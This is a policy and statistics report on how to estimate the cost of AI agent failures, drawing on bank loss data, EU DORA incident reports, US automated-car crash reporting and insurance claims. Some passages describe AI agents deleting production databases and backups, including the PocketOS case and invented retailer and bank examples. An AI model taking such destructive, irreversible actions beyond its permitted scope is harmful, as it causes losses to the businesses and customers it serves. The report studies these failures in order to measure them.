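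The Cloud Security Alliance's minimum for logging includes prompts, outputs, tool calls and document searches, which would cover much of the middle of this list. The model's written reasoning is not among the eight fields because it is sensitive and sometimes misleading. Companies should still keep it. Analysts can usually establish without it that a model chose a bad action, but they may need it to work out why.

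The analysts also need a common test for what counts as a cause. For each suspected fault, they could ask whether the loss would have been avoided or smaller without it. In the retailer's case, both analysts would probably list the agent's choice of command, its excessive permissions, the lack of a confirmation step and the unusable backup. They might still disagree about which was the main cause, so the form should let them list several.

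Ezell and colleagues do not test whether different investigators would reach the same findings using their framework. A small study could test this by giving two analysts the same 50 records and comparing the causes they list. If the analysts often disagreed about the same kind of failure, the form would need another field or a clearer definition.

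## How do banks, insurers and car regulators collect loss figures?

Banks record what their own mistakes cost them, insurers record what they pay out in claims, and the US car regulator collects reports of crashes involving automated cars. Nobody designed these systems for AI agents, but a bank whose agent loses money may already have to record the loss. Insurance claims against driverless taxis have also given researchers a failure rate based on real use, which they lack for AI agents.

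### What banks record

Besides bad loans, banks lose money through fraud, computer failures, lawsuits and clerical mistakes. These other losses fall under operational risk, which the Basel Committee, the international standard-setter for bank regulation, defines as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed processes, people and systems, or from external events. The committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* requires banks to hold capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) against this risk. The standard calculation for larger banks uses their own loss history, so the rules specify what a loss record must contain.

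A bank must include an event if it cost at least €20,000 after recoveries. National supervisors may raise this threshold to €100,000 for banks with a "business indicator", a measure of size based mostly on income and expenses, above €1 billion. The data must cover ten years, although a bank that is new to the method can start with five. For each event, the bank records:

- the gross loss
- money recovered from insurers, and separately from anyone else
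- the dates when the event began, when the bank discovered it and when the loss entered the accounts
- the causes, in more detail for larger losses

Gross loss includes legal fees, settlements and the cost of repairs, but excludes improvements. If a bank spends €30,000 restoring a database and another €200,000 on a better backup system, only the €30,000 counts.

The three dates are useful because some failures take a long time to surface. Suppose a bank's agent starts miscalculating interest in March, an auditor notices in September, and the bank compensates customers the following year. An analyst who knows how long such delays usually last can estimate how many recent losses are still missing from the data.

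Banks must group all losses with a common root cause into one event. If a faulty update leads an agent to overpay 300 customers by €100 each, the bank records one loss of €30,000, which is above the basic threshold, even though each €100 loss would be too small to include. The rule helps decide whether repeats of a failure count as one incident or many, but only within a single bank. If the same update causes losses at 40 banks, each records its own event, and the rules don't link them.

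### Finding the agents in the data

The Basel Committee sorts losses into seven broad types, such as external fraud and damage to physical assets, and none is specifically for AI. An agent's mistake could belong under "Model / system misoperation", but the committee's table also lists data entry errors, software failures, product defects caused by model errors, and problems with outsourcing. So two banks could easily classify the same failure differently.

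A bank could solve this by flagging losses that involve AI agents, without creating a new event type. The Basel Committee faced a similar problem with climate change, which can cause losses through storm damage, power cuts and lawsuits over misleading "green" products. It suggests that banks mark climate-related losses in their databases where feasible, for example with a flag. Banks could also add an AI agent flag to old records that describe the cause well enough.

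Banks' loss data also leave out some losses from outsourcing. A bank records a loss it is responsible for even if a supplier caused it, but not a loss that the supplier pays for. If an agent's vendor compensates a bank's customers directly, the bank's records will understate what the failure cost.

### Why a bank might hide a loss

Under the Basel rules, a bank's capital requirement for operational risk is its business indicator component, which depends on its size, multiplied by an internal loss multiplier:

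*multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (loss component ÷ business indicator component)^0.8)*

The loss component is 15 times the bank's average annual losses. A bank with a business indicator of €2 billion has a business indicator component of €270 million. If the bank loses an average of €18 million a year, the loss component is also €270 million, so the multiplier is 1 and the bank must hold €270 million. If it loses an average of €36 million a year, the multiplier is about 1.24 and the requirement rises to about €335 million.

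Recording a loss can be expensive for a bank for ten years, which gives it a reason to leave some losses out. The Basel Committee counters this by requiring regular audits. A bank whose data fall short of the standards must hold at least the full business indicator component in capital, and its supervisor can impose a multiplier above 1.

Supervisors can also remove the temptation by setting the multiplier at 1 for every bank. The EU has done this, according to a European Banking Authority (EBA) paper reproduced by RegAlert. EU banks with a business indicator above €750 million must still keep the loss data. Under the Basel rules, banks whose indicator is above €1 billion must also publish their total losses for each of the ten years, whatever the multiplier. The public sees only the totals, not the individual events, so it could not tell how much of a total came from AI agents.

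### Sharing losses through ORX

Few banks have had enough very large losses to estimate how often such losses happen, so many banks share their data. ORX, a member-owned non-profit association founded in 2002, has more than 140 financial firms as members, according to ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Summary Report 2026* (2026). It had only 36 members in its first five years, but they pooled 63,554 events with losses of €21.8 billion, according to *ORX report rounds up loss events for members*. Under the right conditions, competitors will evidently share what their failures cost, and it helps that banks have to collect much of this information for their regulators anyway.

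A few events account for much of the total loss in the pooled data. Financial IT reported that the average loss in 2021 was €236,717 and that the ten largest losses came to €5.9 billion, or 29% of the total. Those figures imply about 86,000 events, with an average loss of about €168,000 if the largest ten are excluded. An analyst who missed those ten would underestimate the total by 29%, even with complete records of everything else.

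ORX reports that banks' latest losses were the lowest in five years, yet the severity of one event type tripled. Agent losses might be just as uneven, but nobody has the data to check. Average losses would hide such changes in particular kinds of failure.

Shared definitions make the figures fairly comparable, although national rules differ. Canada's threshold is CAD 30,000, according to ORX, and some supervisors let smaller firms leave loss history out of the calculation. The pool excludes companies outside finance, so it would not include a retailer's loss from a deleted database.

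Outsiders can buy some of the results. ORX's *Annual Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Report* (2024), which covers the frequency and size of losses from 2018 to 2023, was free to members and cost everyone else £1,500. ORX also sells access to a separate database of publicly reported losses. ORX (2026) says it classifies each loss by more than 50 features, including country, business line and type of event. This database gives much more detail on financial losses than the public AI incident collections do, but it has the same bias towards failures that become public.

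### Computer incidents at EU financial firms

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies since January 2025. It requires them to report major computer incidents to their supervisors, whether the cause is an attack, a fault or human error. The AI Act leaves much of finance to rules like DORA, so these rules matter for AI agents even though they don't mention agents.

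European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets six thresholds:

| Criterion | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients, counterparties and transactions | Over 10% of a service's clients, or over 100,000 clients; over 30% of counterparties; over 10% of average daily transactions by number or value; or any client or counterparty important to the firm's business or the market |
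| Reputation | Media coverage, repeated complaints from different clients, a likely failure to meet regulatory requirements, or a likely loss of clients that would materially hurt the business |
| Duration | Over 24 hours, or over two hours of downtime in systems that support critical functions |
| Geography | Impact in two or more member states |
| Data | Damage to data that harms the firm's business aims or ability to meet regulatory requirements, or malicious access that may lead to data loss |
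| Cost | Over €100,000 |

An incident is major if it affects critical services and either meets at least two thresholds or involves malicious access that may lead to data loss. High losses alone therefore don't make an incident reportable, but a three-hour critical-service outage that makes the news must be reported even if it costs almost nothing.

The firm calculates the cost by adding up eight kinds of loss: stolen funds, replacement of equipment and software, staff, contractual penalties, compensation to customers, lost revenue, communications, and advisers. The total is a gross loss, so recoveries aren't deducted, and the firm must estimate any amount it doesn't know. Improvements and insurance premiums don't count, as in the Basel rules. The European Commission wanted the two methods to be as consistent as possible because banks have to use both. But DORA's list explicitly includes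 staff time and lost revenue, which the Basel list of gross losses does not mention, so an engineer's weekend of repairs or a day of missed sales might count in the DORA figure but not the Basel one.

Firms report major incidents in stages. They send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. A fuller report follows within 72 hours. The final report is due within another month and gives the root cause, costs and recoveries. This schedule gives firms time to replace early guesses about cost with better figures. California's law on frontier AI does not require such updates.

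Supervisors can also ask firms to estimate their total yearly costs and losses from major incidents. The EBA's *Joint Guidelines on estimation of aggregated annual costs and losses* are meant to make those estimates consistent. Microenterprises, the smallest firms, are exempt.

### A cost field that many firms left blank

The first year of DORA reports suggests that adding a cost field to an incident form is not enough to collect loss figures. DORA requires the three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), which coordinate financial supervision in the EU, to publish yearly figures on major incidents, including their costs. Their *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) counts 3,383 incidents but gives no total cost.

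Almost 40% of the incidents had a reported cost of zero, and about 10% had a cost below €1,000. Firms left the cost field blank for another 15%. Only about a third had a reported cost of €1,000 or more.

The ESAs conclude that the financial impact seems to have been very limited, but they also give a good reason to doubt this. Firms are supposed to include the working time of staff who handled an incident, even if they had already budgeted for it, so a major incident with no cost is hard to believe. Many firms probably recorded only unusual spending.

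The figures for recoveries were worse. The ESAs couldn't use about a third of the entries because their reporting logic differed too much, and some firms had entered a date instead of an amount. Automatic checks could have rejected those entries, and the ESAs planned to introduce such checks with a new reporting tool in 2026.

The ESAs' count leaves out about 15% of the incidents that firms notified in 2025 because no final report had arrived by early February. These may include some of the most complicated cases, which take longest to investigate. A third party was responsible for 29% of the incidents. When one supplier's failure disrupts many banks, each bank reports its own share of the damage. This is useful for adding up costs, but dozens of reports can describe a single fault.

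The ESAs report 0.18 major incidents per firm and 0.57 per bank. Dividing by the number of firms is crude, because a bank with 20 million customers counts the same as one with 20,000.

### Would an agent's failure at a bank count?

If an agent loses a bank's money, the incident could appear in the Basel data, a DORA report, both or neither. Four invented cases show how the thresholds work, assuming the agent supports a critical service.

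| Failure | Basel loss data | DORA report |
|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes account records; app is down for three hours; repairs cost €80,000 | Yes, unless the threshold is €100,000 | Probably, because of the downtime and damaged data |
| Agent sends €300,000 to the wrong customers; bank recovers €250,000 | Yes at €20,000, no at €100,000 | Probably not, because only the cost threshold is met |
| Agent makes 1,000 mistakes that cost €50 each | Depends on whether they share a root cause | Probably not |
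| Agent tries to delete records and a safeguard stops it | No | No |

The wrong payments show why it matters whether a threshold uses gross or net loss. Under DORA, the bank would count the whole €300,000, whereas the Basel Committee would compare the remaining €50,000 with its threshold. The bank would have to file a DORA report only if the incident also met a second condition, such as repeated complaints, which are unlikely from people who received money by mistake.

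The 1,000 small mistakes are harder to classify. A bank could treat each one as a separate error and record nothing, or attribute them all to one weakness in the agent's model and record a single loss of €50,000. Bank regulators wrote the grouping rule with events like natural disasters and data breaches in mind, where the common cause is usually obvious. Finding a common cause for an agent's mistakes might take a lot of investigation.

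Even if a failure appears in both systems, an outsider would struggle to find it. DORA's broad categories of root cause are malicious actions, process failures, system failures, human errors and external events, and an agent's mistake could plausibly fit several of them. Some losses from agents may already be in these databases without being labelled as such.

### Crash reports for automated cars

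Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required the manufacturers and operators it names to report crashes involving automated cars. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, covers both automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed but need a human driver to pay attention the whole time.

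For either kind of system, a company must report a crash within five days if someone was killed or sent to hospital, an airbag went off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was hit. If the car had an automated driving system, a crash also qualifies if any vehicle needs towing. In each case, the system must have been on at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and its end.

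Companies must include less serious crashes involving automated driving systems in a monthly report if the expected property damage exceeds $1,000. Below $1,000, a company must still report the crash if its car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or an object. These rules leave out many minor crashes in which someone else drove into a stationary robotaxi.

These triggers are easier to apply than "serious harm to property" or "loss of control" because they are clear-cut events, such as an airbag inflating. The reporting period starts when the company receives notice of a crash from any source, including a lawsuit or a news article, even if it has not verified the facts. A company that fails to report faces fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

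The public can download most of the data. NHTSA lets companies request confidentiality for only three fields: the version of the automation system, whether the car was operating within its intended conditions, and the written description. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that each crash also has an identifier linking different companies' reports about it, although the link can fail if details are missing. The agency's description of the public files lists the vehicle, the road conditions and what the car hit, but no repair cost. The $1,000 figure only helps determine which crashes appear in the data.

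### Counts without miles

NHTSA does not require companies to report how many cars they have or how far the cars travel, so nobody can calculate crashes per mile from the crash reports alone. Suppose one company's cars crash 100 times in 50 million miles and another's crash 20 times in 4 million. The first company would report five times as many crashes, even though its crash rate is lower, at two per million miles compared with five.

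Differences in how companies find out about crashes distort the counts further. A company whose cars automatically send back data may learn almost immediately that an airbag has inflated. Another may hear of a crash only if the owner complains, and may never learn that the driver-assistance system was on. The better-informed company will report more crashes. The same would happen with AI agents if one vendor could read every trace on its own servers and another sold software that customers ran themselves.

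A change in reporting rules can also look like a change in safety. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of another vehicle hitting an automated car and causing less than $1,000 of damage, with no serious consequences. Companies had to report such a crash before the 2025 amendment but no longer have to. Fewer reports after June 2025 would therefore not necessarily mean fewer crashes.

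NHTSA accepts these limits because it uses the reports to decide what to investigate. *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice NHTSA published in May, describes the order as an early-warning mechanism that is not currently designed for normalised comparisons. The agency decided to keep the order in its current form and plans to write it into permanent regulations. It rejected a suggestion to collect near misses, saying this would increase the burden on companies. It estimates that the reports take the industry 19,208 hours a year.

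### Waymo's insurance claims

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, knows how far its cars travel, so it could work with the reinsurer Swiss Re to compare their insurance claims per mile with those of human drivers. In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024) counted liability claims over 25.3 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel. For human drivers, they used Swiss Re data on more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles, adjusted for where Waymo operates.

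| | Waymo claims | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% |

Waymo's cars are newer than most, so the researchers also compared them with recent human-driven models. The reductions were almost as large, at 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries.

Luck could have kept the number of injury claims as low as two. But even if Waymo's true average over that distance were seven claims, near the top of the range statistically compatible with two, it would still be far below 26. A bigger concern is that the researchers worked for Waymo and Swiss Re, and outsiders can't check the underlying claims. Claims can also take years to settle, and both of Waymo's injury claims were still open.

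Insurance claims allow a fairer comparison between human drivers and automated cars than crash reports do, because they count the same kind of event for both. Human drivers often don't tell the police about a minor collision, while an automated car's sensors record every bump. A claim requires somebody to ask for money, whoever was driving, so claims data miss damage that nobody claims for. The study also compared the number of claims rather than the sums paid, so it doesn't provide an expected loss per mile.

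Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025) later extended the comparison to crashes. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries over 56.7 million miles than they would have expected from human drivers. They could calculate a rate because Waymo had mileage data, which NHTSA doesn't collect.

Repeating the Waymo study for AI agents would require a human baseline as well as a count of tasks. Car insurers have decades of claims against human drivers, but no comparable record exists of how often employees delete a database or pay the wrong refund, partly because companies usually absorb those losses themselves. Banks might be the best place to start, since their loss data already include clerical errors by people.

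### Insurance for AI agents

An insurer checks a loss before paying for it, so a settled claim is better evidence than a social media post or a company's first estimate. But no insurer seems to have published claims data on AI agents.

Some policies cover AI failures. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London for legal claims that arise when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The policy could pay for claims that arose because a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, but it might not pay if accuracy stayed at 95% and one of the chatbot's usual errors was very expensive. Insurers would therefore learn more from these claims about models that deteriorate than about the ordinary mistakes of models that work as tested.

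Other insurers have tried to avoid the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury and property damage arising from generative AI. In 2025, W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, drafted an "absolute" exclusion for any actual or alleged use of AI. It is meant for several kinds of liability policy, including cover for professional mistakes.

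An insurer that uses exclusions like these could go a year without paying an AI claim, however much its customers' agents had cost them. Many older policies neither include nor exclude AI. If an insurer pays for an agent's mistake under a cyber or professional liability policy, the claim may look like any other unless the claims handler records that an agent was involved.

Insurance payments exclude the part of each loss that falls within the deductible. If the retailer whose agent deleted its orders had a policy with a $25,000 deductible, the insurer would pay $55,000 of the $80,000 loss. Total payments would therefore leave out $25,000 of that loss and all of any loss below $25,000. A researcher would need the gross loss and the policy terms as well as the payment. To calculate a rate, the researcher would also need a count of the insured agents' tasks.

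## Can total losses be estimated from incomplete reports?

Statisticians can estimate a total from incomplete records with fairly simple arithmetic. For AI agents, however, nobody has measured the inputs, such as the share of failures that people report or the number of tasks agents perform. Modest changes in those inputs can make the estimate several times larger or smaller.

### Correcting for missing reports

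Take an invented example. In one year, agents perform 10 million tasks, and an authority receives 30 reports of failures with an average loss of $8,000. If the chance that somebody reports a failure is 20%, the 30 reports imply 150 failures:

*30 ÷ 0.20 = 150 failures*

*150 × $8,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = $0.12 per task*

If each failure has only a 5% chance of being reported, the same reports imply 600 failures and an expected loss of $0.48 per task. The reports don't show which reporting rate is right, so the analyst has to get it from another source. Even if the rate is exactly 20%, random variation means that 30 reports could plausibly come from as few as 110 failures or as many as 210.

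This calculation also assumes that people report cheap and expensive failures equally often, which is probably wrong. Suppose the 30 reports are a mixture:

| Size of failure | Reports | Share reported | Actual failures | Average loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20 | 5% | 400 | $1,000 | $400,000 |
| Large | 10 | 50% | 20 | $22,000 | $440,000 |

The average reported loss is still $8,000, but the true total is $840,000, or about $0.08 per task. Even an analyst who knew there had been 420 failures and multiplied that number by $8,000 would get $3.36 million, four times the true total. Analysts therefore need a separate reporting rate for each size of loss.

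### Reporting rates in other fields

To measure under-reporting, researchers have to find failures that nobody reported. The FBI was able to do this with Hive, a gang that locked organisations' files and demanded ransoms. From July 2022, it had secret access to Hive's control panel and could see who the victims were. In Rev's *Attorney General Merrick Garland Makes Ransomware Announcement Transcript* (2023), the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, says that only about 20% of Hive's victims reported a problem to law enforcement. Companies are much more likely to miss an agent's mistake than a ransom demand, so the reporting rate for agent failures might be even lower.

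US hospitals also fail to record much of the harm to their patients. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, a review by the health department's inspector general, estimated that the systems captured 14% of harm to patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) describes a later check, in which the inspector general asked hospitals about 266 harm events that an earlier investigation had identified. The hospitals had failed to record 49% of them, and it was unclear whether they had recorded another 16%. The higher capture rate may not reflect an improvement, because the later check also counted events that hospitals had picked up through other kinds of monitoring. Hospitals often missed events because they defined harm narrowly, according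 to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*.

Compulsory reporting still missed most events. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* looked at 94 events that hospitals had recorded. Federal or state rules required the hospitals to report 15 of these to the authorities, and they reported five. Fifteen cases are too few to give a precise rate. An official relying on these reports would have learned of about 2% of the 266 events, partly because hospitals failed to report some and partly because the rules covered few kinds of harm.

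For side effects of medicines, *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies from 12 countries, in which the median under-reporting rate was 94%.

Total losses are easier to estimate if people reliably report the worst cases, since those account for much of the cost. People in Sweden mostly do report serious work injuries. Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues (2021), in *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden*, compared a government register of work injuries with an insurer's records. They estimated that 18.1% of injuries that needed no specialist or hospital care were missing from both lists, compared with 8.9% of those treated in outpatient clinics and 3.4% of those that put someone in hospital.

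Doctors have a worse record of reporting severe drug reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction that destroys the skin. Only 4% were reported to the national monitoring programme. But at one Australian centre, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file. The Swedish figures may be high partly because an injured worker can claim money from the insurer, whereas a doctor who reports a drug reaction gains nothing.

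Reporting also varies between groups. Kreshpaj and colleagues found that the two lists missed 22.6% of injuries among workers with the least secure jobs and 15.0% among those with secure jobs. A freelancer who depends on a few clients might similarly be reluctant to admit that an agent had wiped a client's files.

An analyst who applied one of these rates to AI agents would mostly be guessing. The 30 hypothetical reports would imply 500 failures at the 6% rate for drug reactions, but 31 at the rate for Swedish hospital cases.

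### How much do people use agents?

No vendor seems to have published a count of all the tasks its agents perform. Existing figures cover users, hours, tool calls or code changes, and each of these is a flawed measure of exposure.

Vendors most often publish user numbers. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that Codex, the company's agent for coding and other office work, had more than 5 million weekly users in June. By August the number was 20 million, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026). Some of that growth may come from counting more products, since OpenAI's July announcements combined Codex with another product, ChatGPT Work.

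Agents also do far more work for some users than for others. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that the median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours on 11 June, while employees at the 99th percentile recently ran about 71 hours of agent work a day by using several agents at once. Outside OpenAI, the share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose almost tenfold in the first half of 2026. Even if failures per user had doubled over those months, failures per hour of work might have fallen. Johnston and colleagues expect user counts to become less informative, and suggest tracking running time and task complexity.

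Some of this use could not cause damage. In the week before 11 June, about 40% of Codex's responses involved no external tool, so the agent could hardly have deleted anything in those cases.

Anthropic has published figures that come closer to measuring risk. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), it had its model Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents. Only 0.8% seemed to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. The total number of irreversible actions would be a good denominator for expensive failures, but Anthropic gives only the size of the sample, not the total number of tool calls. Anthropic also couldn't easily count tasks, because it has no reliable way to tell which requests from a customer's agent belong to the same session.

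Hours of use are another option. Anthropic says that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Multiplying that by a reliable count of users would give total hours per week.

Outsiders can count coding agents' pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared software project. Agents created 17 million of them in March 2026 on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, according to the podcast AI & I, which interviewed GitHub's chief operating officer. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* tracks pull requests marked by one of six agents on public projects, and its daily averages from May to October add up to roughly 4.3 million a month. GitHub's figure is about four times as high, even though it is for an earlier month, probably because GitHub can also see private projects and unmarked work.

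Pull requests would be a poor denominator for the rate of database deletions, though, because an agent can delete a database without opening a pull request, as the agent that wiped PocketOS's data did.

Agents are also doing riskier kinds of work. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) tracked downloads of 177,436 tools for agents over 16 months. The share of downloads that were for tools that change something, rather than only read it, rose from 27% to 65%. A failure rate from early 2025, when agents mostly looked things up, would therefore be a poor guide to how often agents fail in late 2026.

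### What a threshold leaves out

Even if everyone complies with a reporting rule, the reports omit every loss below the threshold. The amount omitted depends on whether most of the total comes from many small failures or a few very large ones.

Statisticians often describe very uneven amounts with a Pareto distribution, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who studied incomes. It has a minimum loss, *m*, and an exponent, *a*, which must be above 1 for the average loss to be finite. The closer *a* is to 1, the more of the total comes from huge losses. For a threshold *u*:

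*share of events above u = (m ÷ u)^a*

*share of total loss above u = (m ÷ u)^(a − 1)*

Events above the threshold make up a larger share of total losses than of the event count because they cost, on average, *u ÷ m* times as much as a typical event. The table uses an invented minimum loss of $1,000.

| | *a* = 1.5 | *a* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Events above $20,000 | 1.1% | 3.7% |
| Losses above $20,000 | 22% | 74% |
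| Events above $1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 4 million |
| Losses above $1 billion | 0.1% | 25% |

A rule that required reports only of catastrophes, such as property losses above SB 53's $1 billion line, would miss 99.9% of the expected cost if the exponent *a* were 1.5. If *a* were 1.1, a quarter of the expected cost would lie above the line, so ignoring catastrophes would be a serious mistake. But the reports would still be nearly useless for measuring the cost, because even with 100,000 failures a year, a regulator would wait an average of 40 years for one above $1 billion. Until then, it would have no reports to help it tell which exponent was closer to the truth.

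With a threshold of $20,000, close to the one in the Basel rules, companies would report at most one in 27 failures, but the reports would cover between 22% and 74% of the losses, depending on the exponent. An analyst who knew the exponent could estimate the total. If companies reported $10 million of losses, the total would be about $45 million with an exponent of 1.5 and $13.5 million with 1.1.

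Analysts can estimate the exponent from the sizes of the reported losses, but they need many reports. If the true exponent were 1.5, most estimates from 50 reports would fall between 1.1 and 1.9. Analysts would also have to assume that losses below the threshold follow the same curve as those above it. Nobody has shown that losses from agents follow a Pareto distribution.

### Comparing two lists

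If two organisations keep separate lists of failures, the overlap between the lists can help estimate how many failures both have missed. Ecologists use the same idea to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many in the next catch are marked.

Suppose one invented list has 60 failures, another has 40, and 12 are on both. The second list has caught 12 of the 60 failures on the first, or 20%. If it also caught 20% of all failures, its 40 cases imply a total of 200. Chapman's estimator adjusts this for small samples:

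*(60 + 1) × (40 + 1) ÷ (12 + 1) − 1 ≈ 191*

Together the two lists contain 88 different failures, so about 103 are on neither. The estimate is rough because only 12 failures are on both lists, and the true total could plausibly be from about 120 to 265.

The Swedish injury study used a version of this method. The government register had 70,063 injuries, the insurer had 44,075, and 31,189 were on both lists. The simple formula gives about 16,000 injuries that neither list recorded, while Kreshpaj and colleagues report an average estimate of 13,522. According to *Analyzing Workers’ Compensation Claims and Payments*, a similar comparison in six US states found that workers' compensation systems missed over 180,000 injuries, the government's survey missed almost 340,000, and about 69,000 were missing from both.

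The method can work well. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* tested it on deaths at work in Norway, and the estimates from two registers agreed with the number of deaths found by searching four registers. However, the method may work less well for agent errors such as a wrong invoice, which are much easier to overlook than a death.

The calculation assumes that being on one list makes a failure no more likely to be on the other. This assumption is fairly plausible in Sweden, where employers file reports with the government and workers file claims with the insurer. It is not plausible for public lists of AI failures such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, because both rely heavily on news articles. A famous case like PocketOS appears in both, while an obscure one usually appears in neither.

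Famous cases make the estimate too low because they appear on every list, which makes the lists look much more complete than they are. Suppose ten of the 12 shared failures were big news stories. Without them, the lists have 50 and 30 cases and share only two. The simple formula then gives 50 × 30 ÷ 2 = 750 obscure failures, or 760 in total, about four times the earlier estimate of 191. Removing the famous cases corrects the bias, but the new estimate depends on just two matches. If chance had produced only one, the estimate would have been about twice as high.

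Poor matching instead makes the estimate too high. Swedish researchers could match injuries by personal identity number and date, but public accounts of agent failures often don't name the victim. If analysts failed to recognise four of the 12 shared cases, the estimate would rise from 191 to 277.

No comparison of lists can count failures that had no chance of reaching either one, such as small billing errors that nobody notices.

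### Losses too rare to measure

Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that agents cause a $2 billion disaster. This adds $40 million a year to expected losses, but there is a 90% chance that five years of records would contain no such event. The estimated cost of such disasters from those records would then be zero. If one happened in those five years, the estimate would be $400 million a year, ten times too high. Even with perfect reporting, five years of records could therefore give a very precise figure for ordinary losses but almost no information about losses from such a disaster. Five years without a disaster are statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 0.6 a year, or three every five years.

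Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics for rare large events, offers some help. According to the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, in many kinds of data the amounts above a high enough threshold approximately follow one family of curves, which includes the Pareto distribution. An analyst can fit such a curve to the large losses in the records and extend it to larger losses that haven't happened yet.

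But extending the curve that far turns small errors into very large ones. In the table above, the chance that a failure costs more than $1 billion is about 250 times higher with an exponent of 1.1 than with 1.5, and 50 reports aren't enough to reliably tell the two apart. The curve also has no upper limit, whereas a shop that owns $5 million of goods can't lose $1 billion of its own property.

Combining data from many companies gives analysts more cases, and it works well when the companies' failures are unrelated. If 1,000 companies each keep records for a year but most use agents built on the same few models, one bad update could cause losses at hundreds of them in the same week. A year without a bad update would make all 1,000 look safe. For this kind of loss, the records amount to one year of experience with a few models rather than 1,000 years of experience, and vendors may have replaced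 those models before the next year's data arrive.

### Near misses as a substitute

Near misses are much more common than disasters, so they could provide data sooner. Suppose agents send 10,000 harmful delete commands a year. A permission check stops 99% of them, leaving 100 deletions, and backups fail in 1% of cases. If the two safeguards fail independently, the expected number of permanent losses is one a year:

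*10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1*

A company could measure each of these rates within months, long before it had seen enough permanent losses to count. It could then estimate the cost by multiplying the result by the value of the data.

Safeguards often fail together. PocketOS kept some of its backups on the same storage volume as the live database, so one command deleted both. If every company did that and had no other copies, all 100 deletions would be permanent, and the estimate of one a year would be 100 times too low. No one could detect this problem from a log of blocked commands, because the permission check stopped those commands before they reached the backups.

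Near misses can also be a poor guide to which risks matter most, because a company records them only where it has checks. An insurer that set premiums from those records could charge for a risk the company had mostly controlled and overlook one it hadn't.

Comparing the predictions with ordinary incidents would catch some of these errors. In the invented example, the analyst predicts from near-miss data that 100 deletions a year will get past the permission check. If the company's repair records show 300, the check is failing about three times as often as the analyst thought, and the estimate of permanent losses is probably too low.

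## Who should report, and what would make them do it?

No company has all the figures needed to estimate the cost of agent failures. A retailer whose agent deletes orders knows its own loss, the agent's vendor can often count tasks across thousands of deployers, and an insurer sees only the losses that someone claims for.

It would therefore make sense for deployers to report losses and for vendors to report usage. The EU and California laws instead put the main reporting duty on the company that built the system or trained the model, and they don't require that company to report usage figures.

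Customers rarely complain to the government. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which consumers with a faulty product told the shop or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26%, and a government agency 10%. If people treat agents' mistakes the same way, the retailer will hear about far more of its customers' losses than the government will through any official website. The retailer would then be the best source on those losses as well as its own, although it has a reason to understate them.

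Sidhu and colleagues point out that providers and deployers may be unable to detect harm that is spread in small amounts across many people, so only the people affected can report it. A shopper whom an agent overcharges by 40 cents probably won't report it.

### Seven choices in designing a system

Wei and Heim's framework lists seven choices that designers of any incident reporting system must make. The table applies it to two systems that work very differently.

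| Choice | Options | California's SB 53 | Aviation Safety Reporting System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Closer to accountability | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, outsiders, companies, employees, governments | Developers and the public, to a disaster agency | Mostly aviation workers, to NASA |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | Safety and security | Safety |
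| How far the risk developed | Hazard, situation, near miss, harm | Mostly harm | Mostly hazards and near misses |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for developers, voluntary for the public | Voluntary |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential, anonymous | Confidential | Confidential, then deleted |
| What happens next | Sharing, publication, audit, regulatory action | Sharing within government, annual summary | Safety alerts, anonymous public database |

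A "situation" is a hazard in conditions where it could do harm, such as an agent with excessive permissions starting work on a live database.

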